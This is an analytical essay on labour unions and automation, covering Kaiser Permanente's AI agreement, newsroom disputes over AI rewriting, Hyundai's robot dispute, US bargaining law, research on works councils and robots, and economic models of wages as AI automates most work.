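The hardest argument was over when workers should get involved. The unions wanted a say from "inception", when Kaiser decides what problem a tool should solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser plans the tool's introduction, after choosing the product. One manager warned that promising to involve workers at inception would lead to grievances, because ideas and pilot projects start all over the organisation and nobody could keep track of them all.

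The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use. Management answered that compiling one might not be feasible, because Kaiser's regions and departments buy their own technology. The explanation is fair, but it also means that nobody could give the unions a full list of the tools they were bargaining over.

### What Kaiser must do before it uses AI

The agreed text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), says that employee input "will be incorporated" into the life of a technology, which "may include" defining the problem, designing the solution, training and evaluation. Kaiser therefore has to take input at some stage, but the text doesn't specify which one and doesn't use the word "inception".

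The human review clause requires AI to complement clinical judgement and professional practice, with "the ability to intervene, as appropriate". The unions had wanted to protect staff without a professional licence who disagree with an AI recommendation, and managers had replied that licensed clinicians already make the decisions by law. The phrase "professional practice" extends the principle to non-clinical staff, although the meaning of "as appropriate" is open to dispute.

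Kaiser's firmest duty is to inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI it will use to monitor productivity or performance. Kaiser does not have to give a minimum number of days' notice or get consent. A union that thinks Kaiser has broken this rule must use the dispute procedure in its local contract.

For larger projects, Kaiser and the unions were to set up a national task force within 120 days of ratification, with five members from each side. It discusses and makes recommendations on technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. It can also take up hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers are meant to receive training so that they can propose uses for AI.

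None of this lets the unions stop or delay a system the way a German works council can. Even if a nurse persuaded the task force that a scheduling program was dangerous, Kaiser could still install it. The text does preserve any existing local duty to give notice and bargain over a system's impact.

Kochan and colleagues conclude that the agreement's preamble, which contains the principles on voice, ethics and human judgement, sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' flyer, *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026), lists "guardrails" among the gains and describes a commitment that AI will "support—not replace—workers", but the agreement's article on AI contains no commitment against replacing workers.

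The researchers praise the deal as a whole and call it a landmark. Their praise is less persuasive than their criticism, because Kochan had helped shape the approach before observing it and both sides could comment on a draft of the study. The researchers also watched people write the agreement but not use it, and in July 2026 they still described the launch of the task force as a next step. They noticed that few of the managers in the room chose Kaiser's technology, and urged the company to put the executives who do on the task force.

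Despite their goodwill over AI, the unions and Kaiser disagreed over pay. The unions struck for five days in October 2025, and the largest group of Southern California and Hawaii clinicians struck for four weeks early in 2026. Kaiser abandoned national bargaining in February and dealt with each local union separately. The unions eventually accepted the raise Kaiser had offered in October, 21.5% over four years. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced that members had ratified 52 local contracts by April. The AI terms remained as an addendum.

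### Kaiser's older promise on jobs

The AI negotiators said little about layoffs because an earlier deal already covered them. In the Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999), Kaiser commits to "re-deploy, not lay-off" displaced workers and aims to find them a comparable job with similar hours, shift and location. Someone who has to take a lower-paid job keeps the old rate for at least a year. A technician moved from a $40-an-hour job to a $30 one would earn $40 for the first year and normally $30 after that, unless a vacancy opened in the old job.

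This protects people better than most AI clauses because workers don't have to prove that a machine displaced them. In 1999, a critic of the pact conceded that the year of security was unusually strong, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections*.

But the pact makes an exception for "extraordinary circumstances", which Kaiser's leadership identifies. The pact's examples include "technological changes which impact job classifications". The two sides must then hold a high-level joint review to decide what is appropriate. Kaiser could therefore invoke the exception if AI replaced most medical coders or appointment clerks, when those workers would most need the rule.

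Kaiser's workers also have a bonus plan tied to performance targets, and an earlier joint task force on costs looked for savings to help meet them. The 2026 deal raised the maximum bonus for years when a region misses its financial threshold from $1,000 to $1,400. Money saved by AI could reach workers through these bonuses, but the plan does not set aside a share for them. The deal also raised Kaiser's contribution to a training fund from 0.5% to 0.7% of payroll, plus $4 million a year, some of which pays for moving displaced workers into new jobs.

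### Layoffs as a "direct result" of AI

Eastern Illinois University's 2026 memorandum with the University Professionals of Illinois sounds stronger than the Kaiser text. As AFT quotes it, the university promises that generative AI will support employees' expertise, "not replace it". The university "shall" not eliminate union jobs through layoffs "as a direct result" of using the technology, and it "should" not reduce anyone's appointment level for that reason. An arbitrator might well read "should" as weaker than "shall".

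An employer can cut jobs without laying anyone off. Suppose a university has 100 lecturers and 6% of them leave each year. If it stops hiring and uses AI to cover the missing work, it will have 73 lecturers after five years without having broken its promise not to lay anyone off. People who would have applied for the other 27 jobs lose out, as would-be applicants did on the docks and in the newspaper composing rooms.

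The University of Toronto announced that it would save 20 million Canadian dollars in a year by not replacing staff who left, according to *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026). It did not attribute the cuts to AI. The plan still brought more than 6,100 staff close to a strike, and their new contract includes extra job protections and a letter of intent on AI. The letter recognises the need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer AI training and monitor AI's effect on administrative work.

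An employer can also give another reason for a layoff. A university might buy tutoring software, find that it can run bigger classes, and then dismiss lecturers, citing a fall in enrolment. The software made the dismissals possible, but the union would have to show that they were a *direct* result of it, and the university holds most of the evidence. In practice, budgets, student numbers and technology change together, so both sides could have a reasonable case.

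The Pacific dockworkers' income guarantee once had a similar gap but now applies whatever the cause. A university union could ask for the same, or for a presumption that AI caused any layoffs within, say, two years of its introduction.

The faculty contract at the City University of New York requires the instructor of record for every course to hold a job title on the instructional staff. To show a violation, the union needs to prove only that a course lacks such an instructor, not why. The clause, as quoted by AFT, doesn't limit class size, so the university could still offer fewer, larger courses.

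### The NewsGuild and rewriting tools

Journalists' problem is closer to the screenwriters', because software can reuse work they have already done. In September 2026, *WHAT WE'RE READING* (Phillips, 2026) relayed a *Northwest Labor Press* report about the *Tacoma News Tribune*. Kristine Sherred, a reporter there, saw a colleague's story. A few weeks later it reappeared in choppy prose without the colleague's byline. The paper's owner, McClatchy, had run it through a tool called the Content Scaling Agent, which uses Anthropic's Claude to rewrite articles for different lengths, formats and audiences.

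The NewsGuild, the journalists' union, put AI policy at the centre of its contract campaign at the paper. The dispute is about bylines as well as jobs. When AI rewrites a story, the reporter either loses credit for it or is associated with sentences that a machine wrote. A ban on layoffs would solve neither problem, but a right to approve rewrites, or to withhold a byline from them, would come closer.

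The NewsGuild's parent union, the CWA, counts 58 NewsGuild contracts with language on AI in newsrooms. Members at the political news outlet Politico used theirs to win an arbitration over AI tools that management had introduced without following the agreed safeguards. According to Allwork.Space, Politico later dismantled the tools. Notice and consultation clauses can therefore give workers substantial protection if an arbitrator is willing to enforce them, although an employer that follows the procedure may still introduce the same tool. Allwork.Space also describes an agreement at Microsoft's ZeniMax game studios that requires the company to notify the union and bargain before it introduces certain AI systems.

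### Hyundai's union and the humanoid robots

Hyundai Motor's South Korean union had far more power to stop production than any of these groups. The carmaker plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, in factories abroad. In June 2026, the union was ready to threaten a strike to win job protection against the robot, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026).

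Partial strikes began in July, and in August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts lost production at about 55,200 vehicles and lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won, or roughly $1.7 billion. Robots were only one issue, alongside pay, bonuses and a later retirement age.

Hyundai and its union reached a deal on 25 August. Members approved it six days later with 61.55% of the vote, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). The deal raised base pay by 100,000 won a month and added bonuses and shares, a package worth an estimated 40.84 million won (about $29,500) per member. Hyundai also agreed to hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028.

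The reported terms give the union information about the robots, but no veto over them and no limit on their number. Hyundai promised to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes" (Prokerala, *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement*, 2026) and to respond to changes in the industry jointly with the union. According to the company, both sides also accepted that robotics and AI are essential to its survival.

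The Korean reporters 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, relay the view that the deal traded the speed of automation for stable employment. Nothing in the reported terms slows automation. The hiring does support the claim about employment, but 500 people are only 1.3% of the union's 39,638 members, and the workforce will still shrink if more than 500 retire.

The union was also trying to influence factories where it had no members. A strike in Ulsan can stop Korean assembly lines, which explains the generous pay, but it can't keep robots out of a plant in the US state of Georgia. Once Hyundai has shown that Atlas works abroad, it will have a better alternative to Korean labour than it had in 2026, and the union may regret not asking for more while the robots were untested.

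### Why employers refuse

Employers in British Columbia commonly argue that AI is changing too fast to be covered in a contract. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that the province's union federation has heard this in negotiations for dockworkers, health workers and teachers. The British Columbia Institute of Technology's faculty and staff union proposed adding AI to the contract's existing rules on technological change, setting up a joint committee, and requiring both disclosure of AI surveillance and human review of AI decisions on hiring and discipline.

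Chris Hudson, a vice-president at the institute, said the pace of change made it impractical to agree on wording. The institute also had its own AI council, made up of its leaders. The union was not convinced but dropped the proposals because AI was not a top priority. The two sides ratified a contract in May 2026.

The speed at which AI changes is some reason to avoid detailed rules, since a clause about a particular chatbot could be out of date within months. It is a much weaker reason to reject a committee, which can discuss each new tool as it arrives. The teachers' union asked only for a committee, and says its employer would not discuss the idea.

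Film technicians in the same province have had AI clauses since 2025, based on wording from American contracts of 2023. Their employers must consult the union before using an AI tool, and workers aren't liable if a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. Crystal Braunwarth, who works for their union, says the definitions still work but need "a revamp". Her assessment seems about right for three-year-old wording on AI, and it suggests that contracts should let either side reopen the AI clause before the contract expires.

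Kaiser's managers raised some better objections. Buying technology can involve confidential prices and specialist knowledge, and consulting busy union representatives takes time. The unions replied that not consulting frontline staff causes delays later, when a tool doesn't fit the work. Both can be true of the same project, but the employer saves time at the start, while workers and patients suffer much of the harm from a bad design.

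Ontario hospital workers may not strike, so an arbitration board writes their contract when talks fail. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes an award of 17 August 2026 covering 14,000 hospital employees. Their union, OPSEU, wanted notice whenever a hospital anticipated using AI. The board accepted the employer group's argument that existing contracts were enough and refused the request, because it found the contract's article on technological change already broad enough to cover AI.

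The union lost its clause but gained a useful interpretation of the old article, and hospitals can hardly claim now that it doesn't cover AI. The union did not win notice of AI uses too minor to count as technological change, and these can add up to a lost job without any one of them triggering the rule. CUPE, another large Canadian union, advises its branches that no single AI clause can protect workers. It recommends using the whole contract, including existing bans on contracting out, to stop employers handing union work to AI.

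### What American employers must bargain over

American law makes the timing of notice especially important. The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain with a union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The employer must negotiate in good faith before making a change on these mandatory subjects, though it can usually go ahead after a genuine deadlock. Other lawful subjects are permissive, which means either side may raise them but neither may hold up a contract over them, so a union can't lawfully strike to win concessions on them.

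Two Supreme Court cases largely determine whether an employer must bargain with a union over the decision to automate. In one, *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Court ruled that the manufacturer should have bargained over the decision. In a separate opinion, Justice Stewart said that this duty did not extend to investing in labour-saving machinery, because such choices lie "at the core of entrepreneurial control".

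*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) concerned a cleaning company that ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its workers there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to stop that part of its business, but did have to bargain at a meaningful time over the effects, such as severance pay. For other decisions, the Court weighed the benefit to collective bargaining against the burden on the business. It expressly declined to decide whether employers must bargain over automation.

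A union can argue that an AI agent resembles the contractor in *Fibreboard* because it does the same work for the same customers, the employer chose it mainly to cut labour costs, and the union could plausibly have offered savings of its own. An employer can answer that software is the kind of investment Stewart had in mind. The union's argument looks strongest when rented software takes over an existing job unchanged, and weakest when a costly new system reorganises the business.

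If the union can bargain only over a system's effects, the employer may already have bought the system when talks begin. The union can then negotiate over severance, transfers and retraining, but it has lost the chance to trade its cooperation for a different system. A notice clause is therefore more valuable than its modest wording suggests, provided the employer gives notice before the purchase.

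The distinction also affects Kaiser's AI agreement. Kochan and colleagues treat worker involvement in AI design as a permissive subject, so the unions could not have forced Kaiser to agree to it. In a March 2026 memorandum to several unions, *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), Kaiser Permanente proposed moving mandatory subjects into local contracts and permissive ones into a separate "Partnership Addendum". Its examples of permissive subjects include the partnership's structure and the frontline teams. OFNHP (2026), one of the unions, told members that the local contracts would give them stronger enforcement on pay, benefits and working conditions.

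The proposal gave the addendum an initial term ending on 31 December 2026, the same deadline it set for talks on rebuilding the partnership. If those talks don't produce a new term, the addendum lasts as long as the underlying partnership agreement. The 1999 job security pact remains in force separately, so the outcome of the talks probably matters less for it than for the AI task force.

Most American workers have no union to receive notice of new technology or bargain over its effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 5.9% of private-sector employees belonged to one in 2024, compared with 32.2% in the public sector, where separate laws govern bargaining. A private company without a union can install the same scheduling or rewriting software with no duty to bargain with its staff.

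## Which arrangements changed who gained

A private employer without a union can keep most of what a new machine saves, unless competition forces it to cut prices or raise pay. Unions have sometimes won part of the saving, usually for people who already had the jobs.

| Case | Source of leverage | Kind of arrangement | Who gained | Who was left out | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
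| Midlands knitters, 1811 | Breaking frames | Return to the old piece rates | Knitters | Women and unapprenticed workers | About half a year |
| Farm labourers, 1830 | Breaking machines, arson | Delay | Men who threshed by hand | Women and boys who tended the machines | About ten years |
| Recording musicians, 1944 | Refusing to make new records | Royalty | Mostly part-time musicians | The musicians on the records | In altered form after 1948 |
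| Pacific dockworkers, 1960 | Stoppages and costly work rules | Buyout | Employers and fully registered men | Men on probation and later recruits | First income guarantee to 1966, a new one since 1972 |
| Atlantic and Gulf dockworkers, from 1960 | Port strikes | Royalty and income guarantee | Regular dockworkers | Casual workers | Royalty still paid; New York's guarantee about 40 years |
| New York printers, 1974 | The Times still needed them | Buyout | 1,785 printers | Anyone who might have joined the trade | 18 years at the Daily News |
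| London printers, 1986 | Very little once Wapping was ready | None | The publisher | About 5,500 dismissed strikers | No agreement |
| German works councils | Legal right to withhold consent | Consultation and consent | Existing staff | Applicants for new jobs | Still in force |
| Screenwriters, 2023 | Strike | Protected minimum pay and credit | Writers whom studios hire | Writers whom studios no longer need | Until at least 2030 |
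| Hyundai workers, 2026 | Strike | Pay, information and some hiring | Union members | Workers at foreign plants | Hiring promised up to 2028 |

The table omits the agreements on notice and consultation in Norway and at Kaiser, which gave workers a say in decisions but no money. Even the unions that won payments probably got the smaller share of the gain. On the Pacific docks, the best-measured case, the first fund equaled 15% to 19% of the estimated savings.

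### What the successful groups had in common

Most of the groups that won money could stop production, but that power did not always give them a say over automation. Hyundai's union won generous pay but no limit on robots, which the company can install at plants abroad. The ILA won a ban on fully automated terminals. Its contract covers 14 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, so an employer can't easily avoid the ban by building a terminal farther down the coast.

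London's printers waited to settle until their employer could publish without them, and they lost everything except some compensation. Waiting did less harm on the eastern US docks, because ships still needed workers to load them. The ILA won its second and third container royalties there in 1971 and 1977, long after containers had arrived. Settling early can also cost workers money. The Pacific dockworkers' union gave up its work rules for fixed payments before anyone knew how much containers would save, and the savings soon far exceeded the payments.

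Job guarantees cost employers on the Pacific coast little because trade was growing and they needed nearly all the men anyway. But New York's printers won lifetime jobs while their craft was shrinking, and New York's dockworkers kept their income guarantee for decades without a comparable boom. The dockworkers' guarantee was safer than the printers' because a whole port paid for it rather than a single newspaper.

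The law's effect is harder to predict. The farm labourers of 1830 had no legal protection, but farmers put off using threshing machines for years. The ILA won a Supreme Court case over the right to pack containers, but lost that right two years later under shipping law. Congress outlawed the musicians' fund in its original form, but the royalty survived under an independent trustee. The law was most decisive in London, where a court seized a union's assets to end its boycott, and in Germany, where works councils may not strike and have only the powers that statute gives them.

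A union's membership may also affect whether it accepts a machine at all. Parker's *Adapt or Resist?* (2022) compares two American cases between 1950 and 1975 and argues that the deciding factor is how many occupations the union represents. This could help explain the New York typographers, who had a single trade to protect. They turned down a merger with the Newspaper Guild, whose members were getting many of the new computer jobs.

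### Incumbents and the workers not yet hired

Almost all these bargains favoured people who already had jobs, as one would expect when only current members vote on them. The clearest exception is the recording musicians' fund, which spread royalties across the whole union. The musicians who played on the records eventually rebelled against this arrangement.

German employment records show whether ordinary factories follow the same pattern. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied 17,721 production workers in 718 plants. About half of the workers were in plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. The comparison had three steps:

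1. They paired each worker in a robot-adopting plant with a similar worker in a plant that had never used robots. Both were in the same industry and type of occupation, and either both plants had a works council or neither did.
2. They measured how far the two workers' careers diverged after the robots arrived.
3. They compared that gap between plants with a works council and plants without one.

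After robots arrived, workers in plants with a council were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than their counterparts in plants without robots. The difference is large, since only about 12% of workers left their plant within three years. Robots brought no such increase in plants without a council.

Councils had no effect on average wages, which fits their lack of power to bargain over pay. But workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, because councils prevented pay cuts. Workers aged 55 and over were also about 2 percentage points more likely to be employed at any firm, while younger workers who lost their jobs usually found new ones. Councils made little difference to job security where labour was scarce, presumably because employers there already wanted to keep their staff.

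Job applicants lost out from some of this protection. Plants with councils hired significantly fewer new people around the time the robots arrived than plants without councils, although robots had a similar effect on total employment in both. The workforce ended up about as large as it would have been without a council, but more of the existing staff kept their jobs.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of whole regions of Germany, supports the same conclusion. It found that new service jobs fully replaced the factory jobs that robots displaced. Existing factory workers tended to stay with their employer and take on new tasks, while most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour force. *Unions and Automation Risk*, which uses data on individual workplaces, reports that automation can increase hiring of junior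 and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancel out this effect.

In *Robots and Unions*, Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022) looked for the same conflict across 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. They divided each country's workers into 18 groups by age, sex and education, and tracked how the share of each group working in industry changed as robots spread. Their coefficients imply the following changes for each extra robot per thousand workers.

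| Age group | Where 20% of employees belong to a union | Where 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | Up 0.5 percentage points | Down 2.6 points |
| 35 to 54 | Up 0.5 points | Down 0.3 points |
| 55 to 64 | Up 1.3 points | Up 0.4 points |

Workers with little education also lost industrial jobs in strongly unionised countries. As robots spread faster, the predicted share of these workers in industry fell from 21% to about 18% or 19% where unions were strong, and rose from 16% to about the same level where unions were weak. Unemployment among the least educated stayed low in strongly unionised countries however fast robots spread. The young and less educated seem to have lost access to factory jobs rather than to work altogether.

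Haapanala and colleagues warn against reading these results as cause and effect. Union membership differs much more between countries than it changes within them, so the study is in effect comparing 28 countries. Another trait shared by the highly unionised Nordic countries could explain part of the pattern. The loss of industrial jobs among the young and less educated was nevertheless their most robust finding.

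Unions may still help some vulnerable workers. Lewandowski and Szymczak's *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment* (2024) studied 13 EU countries between 2006 and 2018 and found that robots pushed more people into part-time and temporary jobs they did not want, but less so where more workers belonged to a union. An earlier version, *Automation, Trade Unions and Involuntary Atypical Employment* (2024), attributes roughly 1 to 2 percentage points of the share of workers in such jobs to robots. Both results could be true if strong unions make jobs more secure but fewer young people get them.

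### Do strong unions provoke automation?

By raising pay, a union can also give employers a reason to automate. Everyone else could lose a lot as a result, judging by Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of automation's effects on 500 groups of American workers, sorted by characteristics such as education, age and sex. In the groups that lost the most tasks to machines between 1980 and 2016, automation hurt pay most between the 70th and 95th percentiles within each group, where the best jobs open to those workers had been.

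They estimate that the savings from automation would have raised American productivity by 3% over the whole period. But many displaced workers moved to jobs where they produced less, which cancelled 60% to 90% of the gain and left an improvement of 0.3% to 1.3%. These estimates only partly support the case against unions, because they do not isolate the effect of unions on pay. Workers also earn more than they could elsewhere because of licensing rules, or because employers pay well to motivate them.

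Evidence on minimum wages shows more directly that employers adopt more machines when labour is expensive. Research reported in Fortune (2026) compared similar American firms on either side of state borders and found that a 10% higher minimum wage went with 8.4% more robot adoption. The absolute effect is modest. If 7% of firms would otherwise have used robots, about 7.6% would after the increase. Accepting low pay does not guarantee protection from automation either. Handloom weavers had no union, and most power looms arrived after their pay had already fallen by more than half.

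Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, tested the link between worker representation and technology use with a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots than comparable workplaces without one, a noticeable difference given that only about 7% of all workplaces used robots. They were also 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics, which about 45% of workplaces used.

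Belloc and colleagues found that the link between worker representation and robot use was accounted for by representatives' influence over training, working time and the organisation of work, along with better sharing of information. They found no sign that the link was stronger where workers had been on strike or where representatives could influence dismissals, as it should have been if employers were buying robots to escape their unions. This fits the idea that robots are easier to introduce with workers' help, since workers who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to hide what they know about the work and more reason to learn to use the new equipment.

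An Italian rule allowed a better test of cause and effect. It gives employees the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees, and firms just above and just below that size should otherwise be similar. Representation made firms 6 percentage points more likely to buy advanced digital tools, but had no clear effect on robot purchases or employment. The results varied with the type of technology and the method of calculation.

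The evidence on German works councils is mixed. Belloc and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Genz and others in which councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many people did physically demanding work. Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with councils were as likely to adopt robots as plants without them. Councils may welcome machines that do heavy lifting but be more suspicious of software that can monitor people. They also have a much stronger legal right to delay such software.

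Councils may also affect which robots an employer buys. Among the plants that Findeisen and colleagues studied, those with councils had no more robots per worker than those without, but a larger share of their robots were the big fenced-off machines that tend to be more productive. Plants with councils also trained a larger share of their workers. The gap was 5 percentage points before the robots arrived, 14.5 around their arrival, and 7 afterward.

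Before robots were introduced, output per worker was about 12% higher in plants with councils than in plants without them, though this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was 30% higher. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils make it more expensive to displace workers, so employers don't buy robots that would barely pay for themselves. This is a good argument for giving workers a voice, but the evidence comes from only about 200 plants, and better-managed firms may be more likely to have councils.

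The effect of strikes on automation seems to vary by country. *The robots strike back?* (2026) covers 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017 and finds no conclusive evidence that strikes lead to more robots overall. Strikes were associated with more automation in countries with liberal labour relations, meaning few rules and little coordination between unions and employers. In more regulated and cooperative countries, they were associated with slower automation. The claim that unions provoke automation may therefore apply more to Britain than to Germany.

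### Moving the work elsewhere

An employer can also respond to a union by shrinking or closing the workplace. Wang and Young (2022) studied American workplaces where employees voted on joining a union between 1981 and 2005. They found that unionisation reduced employment and made workplaces less likely to survive, particularly in manufacturing. They suggest this happened because firms can avoid dealing with a new union and many employers oppose unions. Some of the job losses may therefore have been caused more by employers' hostility than by the cost of the union's demands.

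Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025), writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, make a broader case against powerful unions. They cite dynamics that explain roughly 55% of the fall between 1950 and 2000 in the share of manufacturing employment held by the Rust Belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes. But they blame the structure of American representation rather than worker voice itself, and say that countries with several voluntary forms of representation keep the benefits of voice with fewer drawbacks. The German and Italian results broadly support their view of worker voice.

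Some of the deals in the table drove work away because a competitor could get the same work done without paying the agreed charge. The ILA and its employers cut the charge on Caribbean cargo by almost nine-tenths because ships could use ports without ILA labour, and television producers bought foreign recordings to avoid paying the musicians' 5% charge.

### Why the famous deals are misleading

Ports, daily newspapers and film studios lose money quickly during a strike, so their unions had far more leverage than most. Successful unions also leave historians many more contracts, court cases and archives than workers too weak to get an agreement. The typical outcome is therefore probably worse than the table suggests. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* reports that only 20% of 148 European service unions surveyed in 2024 had collective agreements on AI or algorithmic management (software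 that assigns or assesses work).

The statistical studies have a similar problem, because plants with works councils differ from plants without them. They tend to be larger. In 2015, 89% of German workers in plants with more than 500 employees had a council, compared with 9% in plants with 50 or fewer. They may also have better-organised workers or friendlier managers, since employees have to take the initiative to create a council. Findeisen and colleagues compared workers in plants of similar size, but they could not match plants on every such difference. Their study is also limited to factory robots, which replace different work from the software that most recent union contracts deal with.

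It is also hard to separate the merits of an arrangement from the strength of the union that won it. The ILA's royalty has lasted since 1960, but perhaps any payment would have lasted with a union that could close the ports. Comparing arrangements won by the same union partly avoids this problem. The ILA kept its royalty but lost most of the packing work, and the musicians' royalty outlasted their quotas of radio jobs. In both unions, a claim to money lasted longer than a claim to work. On the Pacific coast, though, a judge struck down the dockworkers' container tax within months, along with the clause that reserved packing work for them.

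## Whether workers keep leverage when AI can do most jobs

The unions that won money from a new machine had members whose work employers still needed, such as unloading ships or finishing scripts. AI that can do most of the tasks in most occupations could remove that need. It would make strikers easier to replace and make other work harder for them to find.

### Pay when the employer can manage alone

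The example from the first section shows what would happen to pay. With the new machine, a worker produces 160 a day and has a fallback of 40. Call the employer's daily earnings without the worker r. The surplus is 160 − 40 − r, and splitting it equally gives:

pay = 40 + ½(120 − r)

| Employer's earnings without the worker (r) | Surplus | Pay | Left for the employer | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
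| 0 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 62.5% |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 110 | 31% |
| 120 | 0 | 40 | 120 | 25% |

Once r passes 60, the worker earns less than the 70 the job paid before the machine. When r reaches 120, output is 60% higher than before the machine, but the worker earns 30 less. If r rises further, the employer makes more money by dismissing the worker, as Murdoch did at Wapping.

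Pay can fall without the employer replacing anyone. In the row where r is 100, the worker still works and produces 160, but a strike would cost the employer very little. Employment figures can therefore stay high while workers lose leverage.

### Why AI differs from earlier machines

A good offer from another firm protects a worker against some of this. Suppose r is 60, so bargaining alone would give a wage of 70, but the employer has to match another firm's offer of 80. A machine that does only this worker's job doesn't affect that offer, but AI that can do both jobs removes it, and pay drops back to 70. Strikers also live partly on odd jobs. If AI takes those and the fallback drops from 40 to 20, pay falls to 60.

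Workers displaced by earlier machines could usually find other work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that past technologies took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. Workers in many occupations could, at about the same time, end up in the position of the handloom weavers, who had no similar craft to move into.

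AI is also easier to bring in than a human strikebreaker. A publisher couldn't quickly find hundreds of trained Linotype operators, but an employer with a working AI system can run more copies of it for the price of the computing power.

### How far wages could fall

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less drastic conclusion than Ricardo, who thought that machines able to do everything would leave no demand for labour. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work, but that each job uses scarce computing power. A person who does the job saves some of that computing power, and an employer will pay up to the value of that saving.

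The price of compute caps what even a very strong union could win. Suppose renting enough compute to do the worker's job costs 60 a day. The employer could earn 160 − 60 = 100 without the worker, so an equal split of the surplus gives pay of 50. A union that took the whole surplus would raise pay to 60, the price of the compute. Both figures fall as compute gets cheaper.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps customer support, does not need to. AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work. It may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, but only where they earn too little for employers to bother replacing them with compute.

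Compute can keep growing much faster than the population, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one human brain, and up to 10⁵⁴ for all machines in the long run. That end state is a long way off. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²². Even on the lowest estimate, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10²⁴, 800 times as much. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage, because computers need far fewer operations than a brain for some tasks, such as arithmetic.

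Restrepo also argues that workers' total wages would end up at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and be better off. The argument covers only total wages, so any particular worker could still earn less. Restrepo also accepts that it fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources.

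Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic about wages. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, AI automates tasks in order of how much compute they require, starting with the least. Each newly automated task raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by pushing workers into the remaining tasks. Investment in new capital helps wages by making labour relatively scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

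| Scenario | How fast AI takes over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | They rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
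| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail left over | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, full automation cuts wages to a little over a third of their original level. The two models give different results mainly because they treat tools differently. In Restrepo's model, workers originally produce everything with their own skill, so they could always go back to that. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also use capital, which costs about three times as much to rent once it can do every job. Korinek and Suh's assumption is more realistic here, since few people could earn their present wage with no equipment, land or electricity.

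Other changes to their model can raise or lower wages. If a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research, wages can recover and grow very fast.

Korinek and Suh also examine a government that deliberately slows automation to help wages. In the 20-year scenario, the government steps in around year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced. Slowing automation therefore makes more sense as a way to gain time than as a permanent policy.

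Neither model includes unions. If a union has pushed pay above the market rate, its members could lose that extra pay on top of any losses the models predict.

### The years of partial automation

Today's economy is far from either model's end state. Autor and Kausik estimate that further automation would lower the American labour share but raise average wages, although wages in some sectors could still fall. While automation is still partial, a union may be able to bargain for part of the growing gains, provided the employer still can't run the business without the union's members.

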